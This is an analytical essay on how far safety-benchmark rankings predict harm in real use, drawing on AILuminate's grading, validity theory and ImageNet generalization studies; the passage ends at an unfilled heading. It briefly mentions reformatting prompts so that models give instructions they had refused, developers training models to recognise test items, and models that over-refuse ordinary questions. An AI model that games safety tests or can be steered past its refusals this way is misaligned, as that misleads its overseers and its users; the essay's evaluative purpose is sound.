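# Comparative ranking and predictive validity in safety benchmarks

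## Background: rankings, rates and kinds of validity

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how safely AI systems behave. The situations may be requests for help with a crime, conversations with a user in distress, or simulated jobs in which an AI agent could do damage. Many benchmarks consist largely of severe scenarios, which designers choose because they are demanding or dangerous and which most users rarely meet. Running every system through the same scenarios produces a comparative ranking, an ordering of the systems by score. The ranking does not show how often any of the systems fails in ordinary use, though readers often infer this from it.

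Suppose that two models, A and B, take the same severe test of 100 items. Each item is a harmful request, and a model fails the item if it complies. A fails 10 items and B fails 20. A reader might draw any of four conclusions, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A did better than B on these 100 items.
2. A would do better than B on other items of the same kind.
3. A is safer than B in use.
4. A causes a stated amount of harm in use, for example half as much as B.

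The claim about these 100 items is true, provided that the grading was sound. The claim about similar items is statistical. If the items are a random draw from a large pool, and the two models' answers are independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5 points. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from just above 0 to just below 20 points. With 400 items and the same percentages, it narrows to between 5 and 15. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

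Adding more items of the same kind does little to support the claim that A is safer in use, which needs evidence from outside the test. A claim about the amount of harm needs even more evidence, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The scores behind the ranking may not show this either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm does not necessarily halve as well, because nobody has established how the scale relates to real-world outcomes.

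### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A's score of 10% might have good validity as a summary of how A answers blunt harmful requests, but poor validity as a reason to let schoolchildren use A.

Reliability is the narrower question of whether repeating a test gives nearly the same score. If A fails 10% of the items on Monday and 11% on Tuesday, the test is reliable for A. If A fails 25% on Tuesday, whether A ranks above B depends on the day. A reliable test can still mislead, because it may give the same irrelevant score every time.

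Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property it is named for (the "construct"). It is doubtful for BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A buyer who picks the top model on BBQ may therefore be selecting for reasoning ability. Desai and colleagues adapted two older kinds of evidence: convergent evidence, which shows that scores agree with other measures of the same property, and discriminant evidence, which shows that they differ from measures of other properties.

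A single test score can also combine several properties. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests used in the public leaderboard HELM Safety. If a single tendency to refuse explained the scores, a statistical model with one underlying dimension should have predicted which items each system passed. Over 81 systems, the best one-dimensional model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. This matters for a ranking because the total counts every failure equally. HarmBench has 100 copyright items and 56 on chemical or biological harm. If system A failed only 40 of the chemical and biological items and system B failed only 80 of the copyright items, A would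 rank first, with a failure rate of 10% against B's 20%.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict a later outcome outside the test. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later earn better grades. A safety benchmark would have it if systems that failed more items later caused more incidents for the same amount of use. Older textbooks classify predictive validity as a form of "criterion validity", the correlation of a score with some definitive standard.

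External validity is whether a result holds in settings, populations or systems other than those tested. The best-known example in machine learning is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into classes. In 2019, researchers remade it by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. The order also stayed almost the same when another team applied 16 ImageNet models to other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rank better than claims about error rates. This evidence favours rankings, but all these comparisons were between sets of labelled pictures, and none measured an outcome such as an injury.

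### Kane's argument

By these definitions, "a valid test" is a loose phrase, because the same score can support one conclusion but not another. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, built an account of validity on this point. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) treats the interpretation of a score as an argument that leads from the score, through inferences and assumptions, to a statement or an action. Validating the interpretation means checking whether that argument is plausible. On this view, validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score rather than of the test alone.

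The later form of the argument has four links. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them for teachers who examine medical trainees on simulators. These exams resemble severe AI tests because the examiner seldom cares about the simulated patient for its own sake.

The scoring link runs from what happened in the test to the recorded score. For A and B, it holds if the grader, often a language model, marked refusals as refusals. Generalization runs from the test items to the whole domain they came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough for it: the items are independent of the model (for instance, it did not train on them), they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation runs from the test setting to real life. This link is often weak in AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks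 Benchmark Safety?* reports that 68% of the benchmarks surveyed rely on isolated single exchanges with a model, although people in safety-critical settings use models quite differently.

The decision link runs from performance to action, and it can fail even when every earlier link holds. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. Similarly, A might be safer than B and still be the wrong choice for a hospital if A also refuses ordinary questions nurses need to ask.

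This kind of audit can reach different verdicts on different links in an argument. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applied Kane's scheme to a price index for AI services that is based on benchmark scores. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability tracked two criteria outside the tests, but generalization remained unproven and scoring failed. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that could be checked behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with newer models having been trained on the questions. On Kane's account, strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for a failure in another.

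Individually sound inferences cannot always be combined. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benchmark study of a base model and a law firm's own study of memos that lawyers have reviewed. Both studies may be correct, but the first may still provide no premise for the second, because the firm's study involves a retrieval tool, a different mix of questions and a human reviewer. Vendors of legal-research tools once advertised their products as free of hallucination based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Similarly, a benchmark ranking and a separate study of deployed models can form one argument only if they cover the same systems, under comparable conditions, with corresponding outcomes.

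### From a score to an amount of harm

To reach the strongest claim on the ladder, a reader has to put a number on harm in use. For any one kind of situation, that number is a product of four quantities:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure given exposure × chance that a failure causes injury × severity of the injury

Exposure is how often the system encounters that kind of situation. "Injury" here means any harm to a person, including financial loss. The total for a system is the sum of these products over every kind of situation it encounters, including routine ones.

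A severe test measures the chance of failure given exposure to a situation, and only for the situations on its list. The testers set the exposure by putting the model in the situation 100 times, much as crash-test engineers drive every car into the barrier however rarely its owners crash. They also stop at the failure, so nobody learns whether a person would have acted on the answer and been harmed. Some graders use a scale instead of a pass mark, as the two judge models on HELM Safety do with their five-point rubric, but they grade the text of an answer, not an injury.

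An example with invented figures shows how much the missing quantities matter. Suppose A and B each have a million conversations, and one in 10,000 contains a request like those on the test. This share is the base rate. Each model then receives 100 such requests, and A fails on 10 of them and B on 20. If one failure in 20 leads to an injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If the base rate were one in 100 instead, the test scores would be the same, but the expected number of injuries would be 50 for A and 100 for B.

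In both versions A does half as much harm as B, but only because everything except the failure rate was the same for the two models. If A is more capable, its rare failures may contain better instructions. If one in 10 of A's failures leads to an injury, compared with one in 20 of B's, the two models do equal harm. A's users may also make such requests more often. Severe tests also leave out everyday conversations, and if the models handle those differently, A can do more harm than B.

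### Comparing two orders

Rank correlation measures how closely a test's ranking of systems agrees with their ranking in use or on another test. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, when they are identical. The table adds three systems to A and B and shows an invented record of incidents in use for all five. Rank 1 is the safest.

| System | Failures on test | Test rank | Incidents per million conversations | Rank in use | Difference in rank | Squared |
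|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 25% | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho, the most common rank correlation coefficient, uses the squared differences in rank, which add up to 4 here. With n systems and no ties, rho is 1 minus 6 times that sum divided by n(n² − 1). For five systems this is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Kendall's tau instead uses the number of pairs on which the two orders agree or disagree. Of the ten pairs that five systems make, the orders agree on eight and disagree on two (A with B, D with E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Because the two coefficients can differ on the same data, a report of "a correlation of 0.6" should specify which coefficient was used.

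Although a rho of 0.8 sounds high, the answer about A and B, the two systems the reader began with, is still wrong in this example. Rho also does not measure rates. Multiplying every incident figure by 1,000 would leave it at 0.8, so even a perfect rank correlation could not support a claim about an amount of harm. With only five systems, chance alone would produce a rho of 0.8 or more about one time in 15, because eight of the 120 possible orders agree with a given order at least that closely. Chance is not a serious explanation for the 0.880 correlation that *The Price of Intelligence* reports between capability and release date, because that figure covers 757 models.

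Even a well-measured correlation may not last once developers optimise for the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) states Goodhart's law as the principle that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Developers who train or select models for a higher safety score can raise it without changing behaviour outside the test, for instance by teaching a model to recognise the style of the test's requests.

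## Documents: what AI safety benchmarks say their scores mean

Benchmark developers often say that their scores are only comparative, and then recommend those scores to people choosing a product. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of AI companies and researchers, has published detailed statements of both kinds about AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that it launched in December 2024. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested with AILuminate and its sister benchmarks, and lists "purchasers and consumers" among the intended readers.

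### How AILuminate arrives at a grade

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. Three contractors supplied the prompts, which imitate malicious or vulnerable users who either ask outright or try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The chatbot replies once to each prompt, with no follow-up. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and gives developers a practice set of the same size, drawn from the same pool.

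A group of language models then labels each reply as violating or not violating a written standard. MLCommons also keeps secret which models are in the group, because a developer who knew could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and earn a perfect score.

A violation means that a reply breached the standard, not that it caused harm. In the specialised advice category, a reply to a medical or legal question passes if it includes a disclaimer, and MLCommons tells its human annotators not to judge whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a drug and added "consult a doctor" could therefore pass.

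The chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the standard. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system and converts the ratio into one of five grades:

| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference system's score |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's percentage |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's percentage |
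| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference system comes from the small open models, which have downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores. This guarantees that at least two small open models earn a Good or better. MLCommons still listed the same thresholds in June 2026.

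The reference system's violation rates are far above the 0.1% goal. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a results page for one model, gives the grade cut-offs for each hazard. For hate they are 5.6%, 16.7% and 33.3%, so the reference system violated the standard in about 11% of its replies. For chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons they are 12.2%, 36.6% and 73.2%, which implies about 24%. A chatbot could therefore earn a Very Good on weapons with 12% violating replies but only a Good on hate with 6%.

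The true percentages are probably lower, because the jury flags too many replies as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms, and they consider its mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. The 2024 prototype, version 0.5, used a single judge model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators checked 660 replies this judge had flagged as unsafe and found only 358 of them unsafe.

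Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias has little effect on the grades, because it is also present in the reference system's score. This defence works better for the order of the systems than for the ratio between their scores. If the true rates are 4% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference system, and false alarms add two percentage points to both, the measured ratio is 6% to 3%, or 2 (Fair), when the true ratio is 4 (Poor). The chatbot still ranks below the reference system. But the order can also be wrong if the jury raises more false alarms for one system's style of answer than for another's.

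### Why most of the grades are relative

Vidgen and colleagues considered three ways to turn a percentage into a grade. An absolute cutoff might rate a system high-risk if at least 25% of its replies were unsafe. Such cutoffs are easy to understand, but the group thought there was too little evidence about the safety of generative AI to set them, and expected that they would have to differ between hazards. Grading by rank might rate the top 10% of systems low-risk. This is easy to calculate, but it penalises a safe system tested alongside safer ones. The group chose to compare systems with a reference model, and kept an absolute cutoff, 0.1%, only for the best grade.

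They objected to grading by rank partly because a rank gives no insight into a system's actual risk. Expressing a system's score as a multiple of another system's score has the same problem, unless somebody has established how risky the other system is.

In a simple example with lower percentages than the real ones, a chatbot and the reference system each violate the standard in 2% of their replies, so the ratio is 1 and the grade is Good. Two new small open models then come out and score 0.4% and 0.5%. The reference score drops to 0.5% and the ratio rises to 4. On the next grading the chatbot is Poor, even though neither the chatbot nor the risk to its users has changed.

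Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve and welcome this because it raises the standard over time. This is reasonable for a buyer comparing products today, because a 2% violation rate is less attractive once 0.5% is available. It is awkward for a hospital that has written "Good or better" into a contract, because the hospital cares about what happens to its patients, and a chatbot's grade can fall even if patient outcomes stay the same. The grade can also stay the same when a chatbot gets worse, if the reference system gets worse too.

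Changing the reference score can change a system's grade but not its rank, because every system's score is divided by the same number. Grades also hide some differences in rank. With a 2% reference, systems with 1.1% and 2.9% violating replies are both graded Good, although the second system's rate is more than twice the first's.

Two further changes between the prototype and version 1.0 make the grades easier to misread. First, the prototype's labels included the words "relative" and "absolute", as in "Moderate (relative) risk". Version 1.0 replaced them with words such as "Good" and "Poor", which readers can easily take as verdicts on the system itself. Second, the prototype gave each system its worst grade across the hazards, to avoid overstating its safety, whereas version 1.0 pools all the replies. With 12 equal categories, a chatbot that failed every weapons prompt and passed everything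 else would fail 8.3% of prompts overall. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test with the same grading scale, imply a reference score of about 15.4%, against which 8.3% is a Good. Readers would see the chatbot's Poor for weapons only if they looked past the top-level grade.

### Disclaimers and announcements

MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists a limitation headed "Relative safety". It says that a good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than the reference system's within the tested scope, not that the system is free of risk. The page also says that the prompts are artificial and the uncertainty is substantial.

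MLCommons was more confident in its announcement. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that MLCommons presented AILuminate as a risk analysis that companies could immediately use in their decisions. Its president, Peter Mattson, compared the need for standard AI tests to the testing of cars and planes. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the results as a ranking, writing that two Claude models from Anthropic had "topped the list" with a grade of Very Good. Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE had the same grade, and the Claude models came first because MLCommons lists systems alphabetically within each grade.

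MLCommons' question-and-answer page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes a Good grade in both relative and absolute terms. In one answer it is a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, and in another it is the "minimum acceptable level". The ratio can support "competitive" but not "acceptable", because the best small open models of a given year might all be unacceptable for some uses, or all be much safer than those uses require.

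MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that advertises its grade to name the system, benchmark, version and language, and to give the date it looked the grade up. They do not require the company to mention that the grade is relative to a reference system. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans to condense the results further into a "risk label" for non-specialists that would support procurement decisions.

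In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how well their safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the accompanying standard as "a floor, not a ceiling". Models that fail it can be broken with publicly known techniques, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. The release also claims that the best and worst systems "on the market today" differ by a factor of over 100, though FAR.AI had tested only four models. The factor compares the cost of finding a reusable attack, which was about $58 for the weakest model. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on each of the two strongest without finding one. The gap is a lower bound on the difference in cost for one search method, and it doesn't measure how many more people would come to harm through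 the weaker model.

The floor is nevertheless a well-chosen claim, because testers who break a model have shown, without any forecast, that someone can break it. Vidgen and colleagues make a similar point about the AILuminate prototype, which they say can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The release goes further when it describes the leaderboard as covering the attacks "most likely to be used". That is a claim about what real attackers do, which a laboratory search cannot establish.

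Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations. Its developers caution that its scores are informative in relative terms. They claim that a difference between two models' scores is informative, but make no claim about the level of a score. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, offered its new Frontier Hazard Tracker to enterprises that want to compare models' safety. One of its executives described the need for evidence of how systems behave under "real-world adversarial pressure". A buyer would reasonably conclude from this that the comparison applies outside the test.

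AILuminate does at least define what it counts as a violation. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the property their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of the articles therefore offered a definition that most researchers would accept. Alignment benchmarks typically had this problem, because they often measure properties with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness". Just 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even counting arguments that the design captured users' intentions better. 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistics to compare results. The review is only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks, because it covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds. It draws on leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it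 leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves. It does suggest that many benchmark rankings lack support even for the claim that one model would beat another on similar questions.

### Does a disclaimer remove the need for predictive evidence?

A developer who makes no predictions from a test could argue that they don't need evidence that it predicts anything. Kane's account of validity seems to support this, since it requires evidence only for the interpretation that someone actually proposes. If that interpretation is "A violated the standard less often than B on these prompts", the developer only has to show that the grading was sound. That is enough for some uses of a benchmark. For example, an engineer who runs the practice prompts before and after changing a model can see which replies got worse and fix them. There is also a practical case for publishing early, because collecting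 comparable records of harm for dozens of chatbots would take years, and in the meantime buyers would have only the vendors' own assurances.

Ghosh and colleagues also designed AILuminate's top-level grade to help nontechnical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" The grade helps a buyer only if systems that violate the standard less often on the test's 12,000 secret prompts also cause less trouble among the buyer's users. That is a claim of predictive validity, whether or not anyone states it.

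MLCommons states in AILuminate's disclaimer that a good grade indicates "low or lower risk" than the reference system's. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences are. AILuminate measures neither the probability nor the severity of events outside the test. Ghosh and colleagues also concede in the same paper that the list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The phrase "within the tested scope" limits the disclaimer's claim to certain hazards and kinds of user, but the claim is still about risk.

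A defender of the benchmark can reply that buyers need very little from the ranking. If two chatbots cost the same and do the job equally well, a buyer loses nothing by choosing the one with the better grade, as long as the grade is right more often than wrong. MLCommons also tells buyers not to rely on AILuminate alone. This is the best argument for publishing such rankings now, and it requires less evidence, since a weak correlation with outcomes would be enough to break a tie.

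But even a weak correlation has to be shown, and there are reasons to doubt that one always exists. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval of three systems, in which techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against the others. A ranking based on simple pretexts might therefore not hold for users who try other techniques. In addition, buyers rarely choose between chatbots that are otherwise equal. If the chatbot with the better grade costs twice as much, or refuses more of the questions that customers ask, the buyer has to know how much harm the better grade prevents, which even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show.

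A disclaimer can therefore do its job for some claims and leave others as they were. The table applies this to AILuminate.

| Claim a reader might take from a grade | After the disclaimer | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Withdrawn | None, because MLCommons no longer makes the claim |
| The test score is the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use | Withdrawn | None, for the same reason |
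| The system violated the standard less often than another on this test | Stands | Accurate grading |
| It would do so again on similar prompts | Stands | A fair sample of prompts and an estimate of uncertainty |
| A Poor grade reveals weaknesses | Stands | The violating replies themselves, checked by people |
| The system poses less risk than another in use, for the tested hazards | Stands | Outcomes from use |
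| A Good is the minimum acceptable level | Stands | A measured level of risk and a reason for accepting it |

Legal disclaimers do not alter the table, because they don't affect whether a grade is informative. MLCommons provides its results "as is" and at the user's own risk, which may settle who pays if a buyer relies on a grade and later regrets it.

Benchmark developers can also withdraw a claim about risk in use by changing the uses they recommend. MLCommons would not need evidence about outcomes if it offered AILuminate only to engineers looking for faults. As long as it offers the grades to purchasers, it needs that evidence or has to tell them plainly that the evidence is missing.

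MLCommons has considered steps to address a possible gap between its safety tests and real use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of the prototype found problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and began to list them with possible fixes. The version that Ghosh and colleagues published for AILuminate includes the problem that the test may not reflect the distribution or variability of real use. The possible fixes were to take prompts from deployed systems, collect them from real users under realistic laboratory conditions, or invite them from the wider community. MLCommons adopted none of these, nor a proposal to compare the test prompts with prompts from a working product and publish the differences.

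Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use recorded prompts, because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. That is a serious obstacle to building a test from real conversations, but less of an obstacle to comparing the test with them, since a company could use its own records and report summary figures. Buyers could then see how closely the test resembles the conversations they expect their users to have, though not whether the chatbots with better grades cause less harm.

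## The theory: when an order from one severe test holds elsewhere

A buyer who picks the chatbot with the better grade assumes that it will also do better in conversations the test didn't cover. Before anyone collects usage data, arithmetic shows when this assumption is safe.

### Harm as a sum over situations

Multiplying the last two factors in the formula for expected harm, the chance of injury and its severity, gives the average harm that one failure does, or the severity of the failure for short. The expected harm from a system X is then:

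H(X) = sum over s of e(s) × f_X(s) × w(s)

Here s is a kind of situation, e(s) is how often it arises per million uses, f_X(s) is the share of those cases in which X fails, and w(s) is the severity of a failure. A severe test measures only f_X(s), and only for a few kinds of situation.

Suppose that A and B would face the same situations, and that their failures in each situation would be equally harmful. The difference in harm between them is

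H(B) − H(A) = sum over s of e(s) × w(s) × [f_B(s) − f_A(s)]

A's lead on a severe test makes one term of this sum positive. If A is also at least as good as B in every other situation, no term is negative, so the whole sum must be positive. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it lets a buyer choose A without knowing any exposures or severities. No weaker condition is enough, because if B is better in even one kind of situation, a user who meets that situation often enough does better with B.

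If a single trait, such as caution, determined every failure rate, the more cautious system would fail less often on every test. It would then dominate the other system, and any one test would give the right order for all the rest. Stewart and colleagues' analysis of HarmBench counts against this even within one benchmark, because a single tendency to refuse did not explain the scores well.

Without dominance, A does less harm overall only if its advantage in severe situations outweighs its disadvantages elsewhere, after accounting for exposure and severity.

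### A worked reversal

In this invented example, 10 of every million uses are severe and the other 999,990 are routine.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in severe uses | 10% | 20% |
| Failure rate in routine uses | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Severe failures per million uses | 1 | 2 |
| Routine failures per million uses | about 200 | about 100 |
| All failures per million uses | about 201 | about 102 |

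A severe test would rank A first, and that ranking would be correct for severe uses. But B fails about half as often as A overall. Neither sampling error nor poor grading causes the reversal, and a longer severe test would only confirm A's lead.

Adding up failures this way counts helping with a poisoning the same as giving a wrong train time. Suppose instead that one severe failure counts as much as w routine ones. A's total is 200 + w and B's is 100 + 2w, so A is better only when w exceeds 100. If w is 10, the totals are 210 for A and 120 for B. If w is 1,000, they are 1,200 for A and 2,100 for B.

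A buyer who chooses A because of the severe test is therefore acting as if a severe failure were more than 100 times as bad as a routine one. That may well be correct, but it is a judgement about severity that can't be read from the ranking. The threshold also depends on exposure, falling to 10 with 100 severe uses per million and rising to 1,000 with one. So a crisis charity and a recipe website could be right to choose different models even if they agree on how bad each failure is.

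Testing only severe cases is practical because differences between models can be detected there with far fewer items. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, testers need about 155 severe items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 20% (with a one-sided 5% significance test). To detect the gap between 0.01% and 0.02%, they would need about 185,000 routine conversations per model. But in this example, the severe test misses the difference in routine conversations that produces most of the failures.

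Severity weights can change the order of real systems too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that after researchers penalised violations of clinical safety, several more conservative models moved up a medical leaderboard, while models with persuasive but clinically weaker answers moved down. The cases, rather than the weights, may explain some of this movement, since different medical specialties chose which models to assess and the models did not all face the same tasks.

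*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes accounting for exposure by multiplying the failure rate in each hazard category by an estimate of how often real users make such requests. Models refused sexual requests about as often as requests involving violence and extremism, but sexual requests are so much more common that the estimated exposure to sexual content was roughly ten times as high.

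The same paper states that this reweighting preserves the order of the models. This holds within one category, because the method multiplies every model's rate by the same number, but the order can change when rates are combined across categories. Suppose model A fails 4% of sexual requests and 1% of violent ones, and model B fails 2% and 5%. A ranks safer if the categories have equal weight (2.5% against 3.5%), but B ranks safer if sexual requests are ten times as common (2.3% against 3.7%).

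### Crash speed and monotonicity

A car crash test also covers only a severe situation, but car testers have an argument for extending its results to milder ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h, which engineers expect to withstand a crash at any lower speed. Physics supports this inference because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at 50 km/h involves a quarter of the energy of one at 100 km/h. The inference relies on monotonicity, which means that failure never becomes less likely as a situation becomes more severe. Where monotonicity holds, a pass in the severe test also covers the milder cases.

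Stanovsky and colleagues argue that AI has no comparable theory. Nobody knows which features of a request determine a language model's answer, so requests can't be arranged along a scale like speed and the answers at one end inferred from those at the other. To show how much apparently irrelevant features matter, they took 160 dangerous requests from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and wrote each in 20 formats with the same meaning. They tested 11 open models on every version, and another language model judged the 35,200 replies. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between formats, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20%. Sometimes changing a few characters, such as replacing lowercase letters with capitals, led a model to give instructions it had otherwise refused to give.

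The models in this experiment had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. But for models like these, the result is a problem even for a modest ranking. If format alone can move a score by five points, the order of two models three points apart may depend on how the testers formatted their prompts.

A severe request is often a different kind of problem from a routine one, rather than a more intense version of it. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison without knowing any medicine, but it needs medical knowledge to tell a parent the right dose of a fever drug.

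The argument has two weaknesses when applied to cars. Crashes differ in more than speed, and engineers can learn little about a side impact from a frontal crash into a barrier. Engineers can also tune a seat belt or airbag to the speed of the official test, which might make it stiffer than a frail passenger needs in a slower crash, and only injury records can show how much this matters.

Even perfect monotonicity only limits how badly each car can do at lower speeds, and doesn't determine which car does better there. Suppose that 10% of drivers in car A and 20% in car B are seriously injured at 100 km/h, compared with 5% and 1% at 50 km/h. Both cars are safer at the lower speed, as monotonicity requires, but their order has reversed. To infer the ranking at 50 km/h from the one at 100, a tester has to assume that the two cars' injury curves never cross. Monotonicity is more useful for a pass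 mark. If a car has no serious injuries at 100 km/h, it has none at 50 either, so no other car can do better there.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmark performance, because without a theory of causes it can't guarantee how a model will behave in use. This is a strong argument against guarantees but a weaker one against rankings, because a forecast needs only a stable pattern, which people can establish without knowing its cause. For example, universities can check whether an entrance exam predicts how well students will do without a theory of what causes some to do well.

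### The evidence from image recognition

The best evidence for this kind of pattern comes from ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which describes a remake of the test, lists each model's rank on the old and new pictures. On one version of the new test, none of the original test's top 13 models moved by more than one place. Nine moved one place, mostly by swapping with a neighbour whose original score was within 0.1 percentage points of their own, so the order changed mainly where the original gaps were tiny.

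*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found an even stronger regularity across a wide range of models and datasets. In plots of accuracy on new kinds of data against accuracy on the original kind, the models lay close to a straight line, although they scored much lower on the new data. Existing theory did not predict this, because it only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and the order of the models could change within those limits.

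One of the datasets, the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, shows how such a pattern can mislead. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, and models trained only on the wildlife photographs followed another. A buyer could trust the order within either group, but a model from one group could score lower than a model from the other on the original data and higher on the new data.

In the most demanding test of the pattern, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could. They kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each, but chose unrelated classes. They took the pictures from the web by matching captions to class names, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. They fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get, to avoid steering the result towards the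 order they expected.

Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Each design's improvement over the oldest, AlexNet, was also nearly the same on both datasets (the correlation was 0.99). Nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka think this kind of evidence justifies using ImageNet to track engineering progress, as long as researchers make claims only about rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt go further and argue that the main purpose of a good benchmark is to provide a robust ranking rather than an accurate score. If they are right, critics who point to falling scores should look at rankings instead.

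This is an encouraging precedent for safety benchmarks, but it has several limits. The designs that kept their order on ImageNot were each retrained on the new data, whereas a chatbot buyer gets a finished model. Both datasets also required models to name what is in a picture, while a severe safety test and ordinary use can require different abilities. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

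The pattern may also be weakest among the systems that buyers most want to compare. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against new labels that corrected mistakes in the original ones. The old and new scores rose together closely among the half of the models with lower ImageNet accuracy, but less closely among the better half, where several models' answers matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. A test can therefore separate weak systems from strong ones without reliably showing which of the strong ones is best.

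*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes two conditions that helped ImageNet rankings hold but have since been lost with language models. Developers used to train competing models on the same data, but now train them on vast, often secret collections of text, so one model may have had far more practice than another on material like the test. Many benchmarks also merge results from numerous tasks into one ranking, and under some merging methods, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that giving every model the same practice raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, but buyers usually have to compare models as they are sold.

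### Ranking is still measurement

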